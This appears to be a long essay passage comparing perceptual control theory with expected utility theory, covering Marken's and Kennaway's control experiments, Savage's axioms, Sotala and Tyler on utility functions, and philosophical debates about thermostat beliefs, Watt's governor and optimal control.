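Marken (2014), in *Nature of Control*, describes a computer task in which a person uses a mouse to hold a cursor under a target while an invisible disturbance moves it. He divides the variation expected without control by the variation observed. A ratio of 1 means no control, and a much higher ratio means good control. The experimenter doesn't need to know the reference to calculate the ratio. If someone decides to keep the cursor an inch to the right of the target, the average error will make their control look poor, but the ratio will still be high.

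A researcher could use the same method to find out what the driver on the icy road is controlling. A distance of 60 metres at 15 metres a second is also a gap of 4 seconds. If the car in front slows to 10 metres a second and she settles at 60 metres again, the result is consistent with her controlling distance. If she settles at 40 metres, which is again a gap of 4 seconds, she is more likely to be controlling time.

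### Causes without correlations

In Marken's task, the cursor's distance from the target is the sum of the mouse position and a disturbance. To hold the cursor on the target, the mouse position must therefore be equal and opposite to the disturbance. Marken reports that the correlation between mouse and disturbance is usually stronger than −0.99, even though nobody can see the disturbance. The correlation between cursor and mouse is usually between −0.2 and 0.2, although the person is watching the cursor.

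Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, reproduced this pattern with a simulated loop. Its perception P is the sum of its output O and a disturbance D, its reference is zero, and its output changes at a rate of −100 × P. He let the disturbance vary slowly and at random, and the loop cancelled it so well that the disturbance varied 23 times as much as the error. These were the correlations:

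| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and disturbance | no | −0.999 |
| Output and perception | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and perception | yes | 0.043 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between output and perception vanishes because the perception is proportional to the output's rate of change. A quantity that stays within limits rises through any given value as often as it falls through it, give or take one crossing, so over a long period its value is uncorrelated with its rate of change.

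The perception is hard to recover by adding the output and the disturbance if even a small part of the disturbance is unmeasured. When Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the correlation between this sum and the perception fell to 0.132. The unmeasured part was small compared with the whole disturbance, but much larger than the variation that the control loop had left in the perception.

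Many methods of inferring causes from correlations assume "faithfulness", roughly that causally connected variables will also correlate. Kennaway concludes that control systems inherently violate this assumption, so no method that depends on it can work on them. Neither more data nor small changes in the loop's settings will help. Experiments can still reveal the connections, which is why the test uses deliberate disturbances. He describes his point as theoretical and leaves open how much it affects real data from genetics and brain imaging. *When Dependence Disappears* describes a similar near-independence between causally connected variables in other dynamical systems.

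Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, draws a harsher conclusion about psychology. He thinks experimental conditions often only appear to cause changes in a subject's behaviour, when the subject is in fact opposing a disturbance to some variable that the experimenter has overlooked. Suppose each centimetre of mouse movement shifted the cursor by 2 centimetres instead of 1. People would then move their hands half as far to counter the same disturbance. An experimenter who recorded only disturbances and hand movements might wrongly attribute this change to the people rather than the equipment.

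The test reveals what people control, but is weaker evidence of how they control it. Someone who used an accurate model to predict and cancel each disturbance would also hold the cursor still and produce the same correlation near −1. Marken's simple loop matches people's mouse movements with a correlation of about 0.99, but tracking experiments are needed to establish whether a loop with a model would match them equally well.

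### Lenin's pen and paper

Alexander finds Powers convincing about muscles but not about the upper levels. He argues that if Lenin was controlling for communism, hiding his pen and paper should have made him do more of some other communist activity to keep his communism at its reference level. If he didn't, a defender of the theory could say that he had really been controlling his social status, and might have become a rock star instead. Alexander concludes that claims about the upper levels are unfalsifiable. A reader replied that the experiment had already happened, since Lenin did find another way to write, using invisible ink.

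The invisible ink does little to show what Lenin was controlling, because a man who wanted status as a revolutionary might have used it too. But Alexander's argument moves too quickly from one hypothesis to the next. If Lenin had stopped writing and done nothing to make up for it, that would have been evidence against the claim that he was controlling his output of communist work. If he was controlling his status, he should have put up with losing his pen as long as his followers still admired him, and acted if they stopped, even if he had plenty of paper. Either prediction could fail, but no single test can refute the general claim that he was controlling something.

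The harder problem is estimating how far a variable would move without control, which the test requires. Nobody knows, for example, how much less communist Lenin would have become if he had not written. Accident risk may be an easier case. Fitting winter tyres should make a driver go faster or follow the car in front more closely if she is controlling the risk she perceives, but should leave her following distance unchanged if she is controlling distance alone. An experimenter could ask her to estimate the risk with each set of tyres before she drives.

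PCT's own literature gives the upper levels less support than the lower ones. *Behavior: The Control of Perception* has a chapter for each of the first five levels and one 24-page chapter for the rest. Powers said in 1973 that where he had suggested content for his model he had "stepped over the bounds" of his knowledge and had probably made mistakes. Mansell and colleagues call the eleven levels a hypothesis to be tested, though they describe the hierarchical structure as "uncontested", a claim that Alexander's review contradicts. Their handbook applies models of reorganisation to catching and to patients' progress in psychotherapy. Neither application would establish that people control principles or system concepts by the same kind of loop that controls a muscle.

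### Memory and imagination

In the simplest version of the theory, present perceptions have the role that most people would give to beliefs. Powers added memory to the theory. He proposed that every reference is a recording of a past perception and that a signal from a higher loop retrieves it. The driver's reference for a safe distance would be a memory of how such a distance looks.

Moore describes the four ways Powers thought a loop could use its memory. In ordinary control, the loop compares a remembered perception with the present one and acts on the difference. In passive observation, the perception goes to higher levels but the loop doesn't act, as when a passenger watches the road. In the automatic mode, the loop acts but sends no perception upwards, as when a driver steers while thinking about something else. In imagination, the remembered perception goes back up the hierarchy in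 place of a present one, without any outward action. Powers thought this might be how people visualise and plan.

A memory that serves only as a reference need not be a belief, because it specifies how things should look and isn't wrong if they look different. But when people use imagination to plan, what they imagine must depend on the action as the real result would. If the driver imagines braking hard on the ice, she needs to imagine the skid that would follow. Imagining only the perception she wanted, a car that has stopped safely, wouldn't help her. Moore makes this point formally. Someone who can't observe the consequences of an action, because they are hidden or still in the future, needs an estimate of how actions lead to consequences, and can then search for the action with the smallest expected error. This estimate is a model by Kennaway's own definition. It can also be wrong, as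 it would be if the driver had only ever braked on dry roads, so it is reasonable to call it a belief.

Powers's followers could reply that people plan only some of the time, and that the loops that carry out a plan still need no model. This is a more modest theory than the claim that perception, reference and error explain everything. It also keeps PCT distinct from active inference, a related theory in which people act to make their sensory predictions come true. According to *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), control in active inference is partly anticipatory even in ordinary action.

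Accident risk raises the same difficulty, even when the driver imagines nothing. No sense organ can detect a crash that hasn't happened. A signal for risk would have to combine the ice, the speed and the distance according to how likely they are to lead to a crash, and fall when the driver heard on the radio that the road had been gritted. Powers could still call this signal a perception, since he used the word for anything a loop compares with a reference, but it behaves very much like a credence.

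Moore observes that Powers wrote little about how the brain forms its perceptions, and seems to have assumed that each signal is transformed fairly directly into the next. Moore proposes that people perceive by simulating what might have caused the signals from their senses. If he is right, perception itself involves a model, before any planning begins.

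## The case for expected utility

A driver's estimate of the risk on an icy road behaves much like a credence, and how much it should slow her down depends on what else she wants from the journey. Expected utility theory represents the estimate as a probability and her wants as utilities. Its defenders argue that anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if she had both. They also argue that separating the two lets us predict what she will do in situations she has never faced.

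### From preferences to numbers

The mathematical part of the case starts with two assumptions about a person's preferences. She can compare any two options (completeness), and if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). We can then number her options so that she prefers the option with the higher number.

Ordinal utilities show only the order in which an agent ranks outcomes, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. If the outcomes have values of 2 and 4 in the first gamble and 0 and 5 in the second, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first is higher. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, making it the higher one.

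In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed using gambles to measure how strongly people prefer things. Suppose someone would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than Bangkok, and to Bangkok than Amsterdam. We look for a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she likes exactly as much as Bangkok. If that lottery gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 5, it would be 4. The choice of scale is arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so we can't use these numbers to tell whether one person likes Cardiff more than another does.

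Ramsey wanted to measure beliefs too. He looked for a proposition that doesn't matter in itself to the person, such as that a certain coin will land heads. If she is indifferent between getting Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails, and the reverse, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey could then use gambles on the coin to measure her utilities, and use her utilities to measure her other beliefs.

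Ramsey only outlined his theory. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about lotteries whose probabilities are given. If a person's preferences among lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two more axioms, there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The two additional axioms are continuity, which guarantees that there is a lottery she ranks equal to Bangkok, and independence.

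In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived the probabilities as well. Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain his system in *On rereading Savage* through bets on a horse race. Someone who would rather win $100 if Horse A wins than if Horse B wins reveals that she thinks A is more likely to win. We can put a number on her belief by comparing the horse with coins. If she is indifferent between winning $100 if Horse A wins and winning $100 if two fair coins both land heads, her probability for A is 1/4. Savage proved that preferences satisfying his seven axioms determine a single set of probabilities and a utility function whose scale is again arbitrary.

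His method assumes that $100 is worth the same to her whichever horse wins. Pawitan and Lee point out that this may not hold for health insurance, because illness can change what money is worth to someone. Without the assumption, the same choices can fit more than one combination of probabilities and utilities.

These theorems apply only to preferences that satisfy the axioms. They don't establish that anyone's preferences do, and a thermostat has no preferences among lotteries. The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money. Suppose someone who has A will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A. She ends up with A again and less money, and someone could repeat the trick. This is a reason to have transitive preferences, but it isn't evidence that people have them.

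### Independence at the races

The independence axiom requires people to ignore whatever their options have in common. Pawitan and Lee illustrate Savage's version, which he called the sure-thing principle, with four bets:

| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Anyone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must also prefer bet 3 to bet 4. If Horse C wins, bets 1 and 2 pay the same as each other, and so do bets 3 and 4, so the possibility that C wins is no reason to prefer either bet in a pair. If C loses, bet 3 pays the same as bet 1, and bet 4 the same as bet 2.

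Expected utility always satisfies this rule. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, bet 3 has an expected utility of P(A) + P(C) and bet 4 has an expected utility of P(B) + P(C). P(C) cancels out, so the difference is P(A) − P(B), the same as between bets 1 and 2.

The independence axiom makes it possible to value each outcome separately and then add up the results. It is also the axiom people most famously violate in experiments, which is evidence against expected utility theory as a description of how people choose.

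### A road she has never driven

Suppose a woman usually drives to work on the main road but could take a toll bridge, which costs £3. During roadworks, when she thinks the main road gives her an 80% chance of arriving on time and the bridge 95%, she is indifferent between them. She is therefore willing to pay £3 to raise her chance of arriving on time by 15 percentage points, so arriving on time is worth £20 to her. If we count each pound as one unit of utility and give arriving late a utility of 0, arriving on time has a utility of 20.

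One morning she hears on the radio that the main road is closed. She expects other drivers to crowd onto the bridge, so she lowers her estimate of its chances to 60%. Her estimate for the lane stays at 75%.

| Route | Usual chance of being on time | Usual expected utility | Chance today | Expected utility today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 95% | 19 | 0% | 0 |
| Toll bridge | 95% | 16 | 60% | 9 |
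| Hill lane | 75% | 15 | 75% | 15 |

The model predicts that she will take the lane, although she has never taken it before. The £20 comes from her earlier choices between two other routes, and only her beliefs have changed. If she had missed the news, her beliefs would have stayed the same and she would have driven towards the closed road as usual.

A change in what she wants could also reverse her choice, as with the umbrella. On the day of a job interview, for example, she might pay for the bridge even if it was only slightly more reliable than the main road.

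The main explanatory advantage of expected utility is that it lets an observer carry a value over from one situation to another. Vaniver, a blogger who has written sympathetically about Powers's theory, also finds it very helpful to separate what an agent prefers from what it predicts. The advantage depends on independent evidence of the agent's beliefs, such as whether she heard the news, because an observer who could choose her probabilities after seeing her route could explain any route.

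A feedback account would need several additions to make the same prediction. Suppose the lane first leads away from her office. A loop that only reduced her distance from the office would not send her that way, and she turns before she can see that the main road is closed. The account therefore needs a perception that changes when she hears the radio, even though nothing on her street has changed. One of Powers's stored programs could include a branch for a closed road, but only if she had already worked out what to do. Otherwise she needs something like a map, which is a model by Kennaway's definition, to estimate where the lane leads and how long it will take. Powers's imagination mode could use such a model.

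She must also weigh a 75% chance of being on time against a 60% chance with a toll. Vaniver suggests that a controller might do this by simulating the possible results of each plan, with their probabilities, and treating the distance from its target results as an error. But Vaniver acknowledges that the controller would need a mathematical function that does the job of a utility function to tell which plan is better.

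The feedback account is still useful once she is on the lane, because it can predict how she will steer round the bends, which the expected utility model of her route doesn't cover.

### Calculation or summary

The driver doesn't have to multiply anything for this prediction to succeed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that expected utility theory specifies which act a rational agent chooses, but not how she chooses it. Calculating takes time and effort, so turning left or right will often have a higher expected utility than stopping to work out which is better. A habit such as brushing one's teeth can maximise expected utility without any calculation.

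A complete calculation would also be enormous, since just 50 logically independent propositions have 2⁵⁰ (more than a quadrillion) combinations of true and false. The textbook mentions evidence that the brain approximates such calculations with shortcuts in perception and movement. It also acknowledges that people forget to buy soap, or walk beside a busy road because a nicer route doesn't occur to them. Similarly, the driver won't take the lane if she never thinks of it, even if its expected utility is high.

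Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the economists who treat utilities as a summary of choices. Their view lets researchers apply decision theory to rats and pigeons, for example, without first discovering how these animals make decisions.

Most philosophers who work on decision theory treat preferences as mental states because they want to explain choices by the agent's reasons. Thoma replies that the preferences in the theory are too detailed for this. Someone may drink coffee simply because she wants coffee. The theory assigns her a preference for coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. She could have a good reason to drink the coffee without having such a detailed preference.

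The theorems don't settle this dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that the probabilities and utilities derived from someone's preferences may differ from her actual beliefs and desires. But they suggest that the best explanation of such preferences is that these probabilities and utilities do represent what she believes and wants.

The closed road is a difficulty for the view that utilities only summarise choices. No summary of the woman's past journeys includes the lane, so we have reason to expect her to take it only if something about her stays the same when the road closes. Thoma accepts that even the behavioural view must describe options consistently with the agent's beliefs about them. Otherwise, a change of choice caused by new information could look like an inconsistency. These points allow a middle position, in which the woman has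 states that work as beliefs and values and combine roughly as the theory requires, but her brain does no explicit arithmetic.

### Sotala's objection

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Sotala (2010) accepts that an extremely complicated utility function could in principle model a person's preferences. He objects that such a model is often less useful than the alternatives and misleads people about how they decide. He quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's complaint that utility theories don't explain where utilities come from or why they change, and leave out the wavering that often comes before a decision.

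Sotala's alternative is decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. On this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible consequences of her options, and her preference builds up as she considers them. She acts when her preference reaches a threshold.

Sotala gives an example with two options, A and B, and two possible events. If the first event happens, A gains 200 and B loses 500. If the second happens, A loses 200 and B gains 500. If the first event has a probability of 60%, the expected utility of A is 40 and that of B is −100, so someone who maximised expected utility would always choose A.

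Suppose she thinks about one event at a time, and 60% of her thoughts are about the first event. Each thought about the first event favours A by 700, and each thought about the second favours B by 700. If she acts on her first thought, she chooses A 60% of the time. If she waits until one option is three thoughts ahead, she chooses A about 77% of the time and takes about eight thoughts on average. The theory therefore explains why people hesitate and why they sometimes choose differently when offered the same options again.

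The account Sotala describes still contains payoffs and something like probabilities, and he notes that his version treats the payoffs as fixed. It is therefore a better argument against the idea that people calculate expected utilities than against separating beliefs from values.

One reader of Sotala's post combined prediction with Powers's theory. The reader proposed that the gap between a perception and its reference motivates people to act, while their predictions determine which action they choose, with distant consequences counting for less. This fits the driver quite well. The prospect of being late makes her look for another route, and she chooses the lane based on her predictions.

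Another reader defended utility functions by pointing to microeconomics, which uses simple assumptions about how people respond to incentives. It predicts, for example, that people will buy less of something if its price rises, and that rent ceilings will cause shortages. The reader doubted that decision field theory, which researchers had tested in rather artificial experiments, predicted enough to justify its complexity. Sotala conceded that utility functions are sometimes a useful simplification. But the prediction about prices is weak evidence for utility functions, because shoppers who spent a fixed budget at random would also, on average, buy less of something when its price rose.

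### A utility function for anything

Tim Tyler made a much more sweeping defence in reply to Sotala, claiming that a model of any agent whose behaviour is computable can be turned into a utility maximiser. At each moment, the action the agent will take gets a utility of 1 and every other available action gets 0. A system that chooses the action with the highest utility will then do exactly what the agent does. Tyler has said that the same framework covers robot vacuum cleaners and thermostats.

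For a thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 18 °C, Tyler's method assigns a utility of 1 to switching the heat on and 0 to leaving it off. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that it left the heat off in a cold room, the method would assign a utility of 1 to leaving it off instead. The method therefore fits a working thermostat and a backwards one equally well. A utility function that peaked at 20 °C would fit only the working one, assuming the thermostat's choices reflected the fact that heating warms a room.

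Kennaway replied that Tyler's construction is trivial. One must know what the agent will do before assigning the utilities, so they play no part in its choice and can't help predict it. Kennaway called this a "Texas Sharpshooter" utility function, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target round the hole. Tyler answered that the construction does choose the action with the highest utility, and that a common framework is useful for comparing different kinds of agent, such as people and machines. Tyler's construction is possible, but Kennaway is right that it adds nothing to our knowledge of the agent.

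Vaniver distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of maximising utility. In the strong sense, an agent has a known function that it uses to value consequences, and it simulates the future to find the action with the most valuable results. In the weak sense, an observer labels whatever the agent does as utility-maximising. Vaniver concludes that only the strong sense is useful for predicting behaviour. Tyler's construction maximises utility only in the weak sense.

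The driver's case falls between the two. Nobody has examined her brain to see whether she simulates her journey, but an observer could have worked out the £20 before the road closed. That figure also rules out some behaviour. The model would be wrong if she paid to join the queue for the bridge when she thought the lane was more likely to get her there on time.

Defenders of expected utility can therefore make their claim testable by requiring an agent's utilities and beliefs to be simple, and by specifying them before observing the behaviour they are meant to predict. For the driver, a value for punctuality and a few estimates cover many combinations of closures, tolls and appointments, each of which might otherwise need its own rule. For someone who always keeps her promises, "keep promises" is simpler than a utility function with the same result, and a thermostat's rule is simpler still.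 Expected utility is likely to be most useful when people face unfamiliar circumstances and have time to think about them.

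## Whether a thermostat already has beliefs and desires

Tyler's utility function for a thermostat describes only what the device does, while another proposal starts from what is inside it. A thermostat has one signal for the room's current temperature and another for the target temperature, and these look a little like a belief and a desire. If they are, the feedback account keeps beliefs and values in the explanation of behaviour and shows what very simple ones consist of.

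### Two directions of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The list and the detective's record may end up with the same words on them. But if the man picks up margarine when his list says butter, he should change what is in his basket, whereas if the detective has written "butter" by mistake, the detective should change the record. A belief resembles the record because it ought to fit the world, while a desire resembles the list because the world ought to fit it.

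The thermostat's two signals, the sensor reading and the reference set by the dial, differ in the same way. If the dial is set to 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, a sensor reading of 19 °C is wrong, while the gap between 18 and 20 is something for the heating to remove. An open window also lowers the reading but not the reference, as the distinction requires.

The comparator, however, only computes the difference between the sensor's reading and the dial's setting. A sensor that reads 2 degrees too high therefore has the same effect on the heating as turning the dial down by 2 degrees. An observer who saw only the room's temperature and the radiator could not tell whether the thermostat "believed" the room was warmer than it was or "wanted" it cooler. To tell, the observer would need to know what changes each signal. The distinction also assumes that the reading ought to match the room's temperature.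 This is true only if the sensor's function is to report that temperature, and something has to give it that function.

### Dennett's limiting case

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts much of its behaviour, so he doesn't begin by looking for parts that work as beliefs. His "intentional strategy" is to assume that the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works on people nearly all the time. Dennett also applies it to clams, chess computers and thermostats. For example, the strategy predicts that a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it "believes" that the room has reached the desired temperature.

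If we attribute beliefs to a thermostat, we may have to attribute them to everything. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. We could say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He objects that this gives us no new power to predict, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Kennaway made much the same objection to Tyler's utility function.

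Attributing beliefs and desires to people makes their behaviour much easier to predict. Dennett imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who can predict everything from physics. They hear Mrs Gardner learn on the telephone that the caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same thing, but has to calculate a vast number of movements, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. Dennett argues that a Martian who never thought of people as having beliefs would miss a real pattern, because many other sequences of physical events could have led from the same conversation to the same dinner.

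The rule "on at 20, off at 21" predicts everything a thermostat's supposed beliefs do, and it is simpler. Dennett himself calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention, and accepts that engineers can understand it without thinking of it as a believer. He allows it perhaps half a dozen beliefs, but with little content, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism with a different sensor and output could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it believes that something or other is too high or too low.

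The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many things it senses, and a physiologist is unlikely to find one mechanism that covers all these cases and no others. What they have in common is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because one mechanism explains everything it does. Thermostats of different makes work by different mechanisms, but we can say what they have in common without mentioning beliefs or desires, since they all hold a room near the temperature on the dial.

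### Watt's steam-engine governor

Tim van Gelder, whose complaint about utility theories Sotala quoted, argued in 1995 that a simple feedback device need not represent anything. His example was the governor that James Watt designed for steam engines. Bechtel describes how it works in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, then disputes van Gelder's conclusion. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

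If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and s is the speed of the spindle in radians per second, the arms obey

d²θ/dt² = s² × sin θ × cos θ − (g/l) × sin θ − r × dθ/dt

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. The spinning throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down and friction slows their movement. At a steady speed they come to rest where cos θ = g/(l × s²). Arms 25 centimetres long, for example, settle at 45 degrees when the spindle makes 71 turns a minute and at 60 degrees when it makes 85.

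Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computerised one, which would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. He accepted that the computerised governor would use representations, but he thought it was a mistake to say that the angle of the arms in Watt's governor represents the speed. One of his reasons was that the standard explanations of Watt's governor never mention representations.

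Bechtel replies that explanations of Watt's governor do describe a representation, even if they don't use the word. Anyone explaining the governor to a newcomer would start by saying that the flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added a part whose position varies with the speed and can move a linkage. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between the angle of the governor's arms and the speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, but says that a representation also needs a user, and that the valve is the user here.

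Van Gelder then questioned the correlation itself. The arms take time to move, so unless the engine is running steadily, their angle lags behind its speed. If the engine lost part of its load and the spindle suddenly went from 71 to 85 turns a minute, the arms would at first still be at 45 degrees, the angle that goes with 71. Bechtel answered that a representation can be late, or wrong, and still be a representation. Solving the equation for s does give the exact speed at every moment from the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration, but the valve moves with the angle alone, so it acts on slightly outdated information.

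Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the governor's arm angle and the engine's speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel thinks one thing can stand for another even when each affects the other. For example, a driver's impression of her speed affects how fast she drives, which in turn affects her impression, but she still has an impression of her speed.

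Bechtel's argument is stronger than van Gelder's, but his claim is modest. He calls the governor's representation very low-level, and suggests that van Gelder may have been objecting to higher-level ones, such as concepts and symbols. The governor is also a poor example of a simple desire. The speed it maintains depends on the dimensions of its parts, and it has no separate signal for that speed, whereas a thermostat at least has a dial for setting the temperature.

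### A candle beside the sensor

Bechtel draws on the philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan for his view that a representation must be able to be wrong and must have a use. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, sets out Dretske's version, in which one thing indicates another if the first would not have occurred without the second, as smoke indicates fire. Smoke that occurs without a fire doesn't indicate one, so indication cannot be mistaken, but a representation can be wrong because it has the function of indicating something and may fail to perform that function. The metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes, represents the temperature because a designer put it there to indicate the temperature.

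The candle in Kennaway's exercise kept the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the room, which stayed at about 15 °C. The strip is wrong by 5 degrees if its function is to indicate the temperature of the room, but if its function is to indicate the temperature of the air touching it, it is right and the thermostat is working perfectly.

Robert Cummins discusses the disjunction problem in *Covariance II*. Suppose an animal has an internal state that is meant to represent dogs, but a cat sometimes causes it. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this state represents "dog or cat" and was correct about the cat. By the same reasoning, the thermostat's strip would represent "warm room or nearby candle" and could never be wrong about either.

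One way out is to appeal to the designer's purpose, since the strip is there to control the heating of a room. Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the representation. David Papineau explains this approach in *Teleosemantics* (2016) with the example of monkeys that respond to a call. The call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. The thermostat's nearest equivalent to those monkeys is the boiler. A "warm" signal shuts it off, which is useful only if the room is warm. The room is at 15 °C, so the signal is false. Millikan also does not require a representation to be reliable. In Bechtel's example, an instrument for detecting radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if it had only ever produced false alarms.

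The strip is always exactly 5 degrees warmer than the room, so anyone who knew about the candle could work out the room's temperature from the strip's. The strip's error therefore isn't due to a lack of information, and the thermostat would still pass Barta's test of sharing information with its surroundings. That test cannot distinguish a true reading from a false one.

Powers's test for the controlled variable gives yet another answer. If someone adds a second candle, the room gets colder but the strip stays between 20 and 21 °C, so the loop is successfully controlling the strip's temperature. The strip can still be said to misrepresent the room, because the test reveals what a device does rather than what it is for. But what a thermostat is for depends entirely on people. If someone moved it, along with the candles, to a laboratory to keep an instrument beside the sensor at 20 °C, the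 reading that was false in the sitting room would be true, although nothing inside the device had changed.

An animal's states can acquire functions without a designer, through natural selection or learning. Stich describes a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. Some state of the rat indicates that the light is on, and because it does, training makes that state cause the rat to press the bar. Cases like this are central to Dretske's account of belief. The rat's state meets his criteria and, unlike the thermostat's strip, does not get its function from a designer.

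Stich doubts that function alone settles what such a state represents. The rat's state also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch, and that pressing the bar will now bring food. In another of his examples, a dog named Fido hides in the basement when his master fumbles with the door lock, because his master fumbles with it when drunk and then beats him. Fido's state might represent the sound, the drunkenness or the coming beating, and Stich sees no way to decide. If Fido also hid when his master staggered up the path or smelled of beer, drunkenness would be a better candidate than the sound of the lock.

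### What a person's belief does besides

A woman who believes it will rain may take an umbrella, bring in the washing and leave the garden unwatered. The thermostat uses its reading only to control the heating, so a reading that is too high has the same visible effect as a lower setting. Suppose the same sensor also worked an alarm that rang at 3 °C to protect the pipes. If the candle made the sensor read 5 degrees too high, the heating would keep the room 5 degrees too cold, and the alarm wouldn't ring until the room fell to −2 °C. Turning the dial down by 5 degrees would make the room just as cold, but the alarm would still ring at 3 °C. An observer could then tell a false reading from a lower goal by behaviour alone, because the false reading affects everything that uses it.

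For a related reason, the dial setting is a poor example of a desire. If the boiler breaks, someone who wants a warm room can light a fire or shut the window, but the thermostat has only one way of reaching 20 °C.

People also combine their beliefs. Someone who reads 20 °C on a thermometer in a room where everyone else has put on a coat may doubt the thermometer, even without seeing the candle beside it. In a thermostat, each new reading replaces the last, and the device has no other evidence to weigh against it.

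Machines can do some of this. An engineer could put two more sensors elsewhere in the room and make the device ignore any reading that disagreed with the other two. Given readings of 20, 15 and 15, it would disregard the sensor beside the candle. Dennett imagines a thermostat that can also see people shivering, listen to what they tell it, and infer from being in Winnipeg in December that it is probably somewhere cold. It also buys its own fuel and checks for draughts. As its internal states are linked to more senses and actions, it becomes harder to interpret them as being about something else. The simple mechanism could just as well regulate a water tank, but the elaborate one would respond to being put in the wrong place. Dennett thinks that a device with enough of these connections has beliefs about heat and about a particular room.

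Much of the disagreement about simple thermostats is therefore about words. Dennett, Bechtel and Kennaway could agree on when the thermostat with the candle would light the boiler. Calling its reading a belief is harmless, but it gives little support to the view that behaviour requires beliefs, because the reading has only one source and one use.

How the signals in a person or an animal are connected is an empirical question. If a car's speed sensor reads 10 miles an hour too high, the cruise control will drive too slowly. A driver who relies on the same reading will also drive too slowly, but she will expect to arrive sooner than she does and wonder why everyone is overtaking her. If a passenger tells her that the speedometer is faulty, she can correct all of this at once. Powers's hierarchy allows several higher loops to use the same perception, so it could explain some of her behaviour.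 But if her perceptions also combine with what her passenger says and change in response, they function as beliefs, whatever Powers calls them. Researchers can look for the same difference in animals by changing what an animal has learned or wants and seeing which of its actions change.

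## Translating between feedback rules, utilities and expectations

The same behaviour can often be described as following a feedback rule, minimising a cost function or fulfilling an expectation. If the feedback loop that holds a fish near a rock also keeps it there with the least effort, a perceptual control theorist and a decision theorist may be describing the same behaviour in two notations. Mathematicians have worked out when some translations between these descriptions are possible.

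### Which rules minimise a cost

Optimal control derives the best feedback rule from a cost function and a model of the system. *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (Kalman, 1964) posed the reverse problem of finding every cost function that a given feedback rule minimises.

Suppose a fish shelters behind a rock, where the water is still, and the current gets stronger the further downstream the fish drifts. If x is its distance downstream and u its swimming effort (negative when it swims upstream), then

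dx/dt = ax + bu

where a is the increase in the current's speed with each metre and b, which is positive, is the effect of a unit of effort. The fish follows the rule u = −gx, so dx/dt = (a − bg)x. It gets back to the rock only if g is greater than a/b.

Let displacement have a price q, and effort a price r, which is positive. The cost adds up both over time:

cost = ∫ (qx² + ru²) dt

A utility function for the fish would be this cost with a minus sign. A fish that starts at x₀ is at x₀ × e^(−(bg − a)t) after t seconds, so its total cost is

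x₀² × (q + rg²) / (2(bg − a))

At the best gain, a tiny change in g makes no difference to the cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2rg(bg − a) = b(q + rg²), and therefore

q = r × g(g − 2a/b)

No more complicated rule can do better than the best gain, as long as the fish has to end up at the rock. If a and b are both 1, any gain above 1 brings it back. For a fish that starts 1 metre away, the totals over the whole return are:

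| Gain g | Squared displacement | Squared effort | Price q that makes this gain best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.75r |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3r |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 8r |

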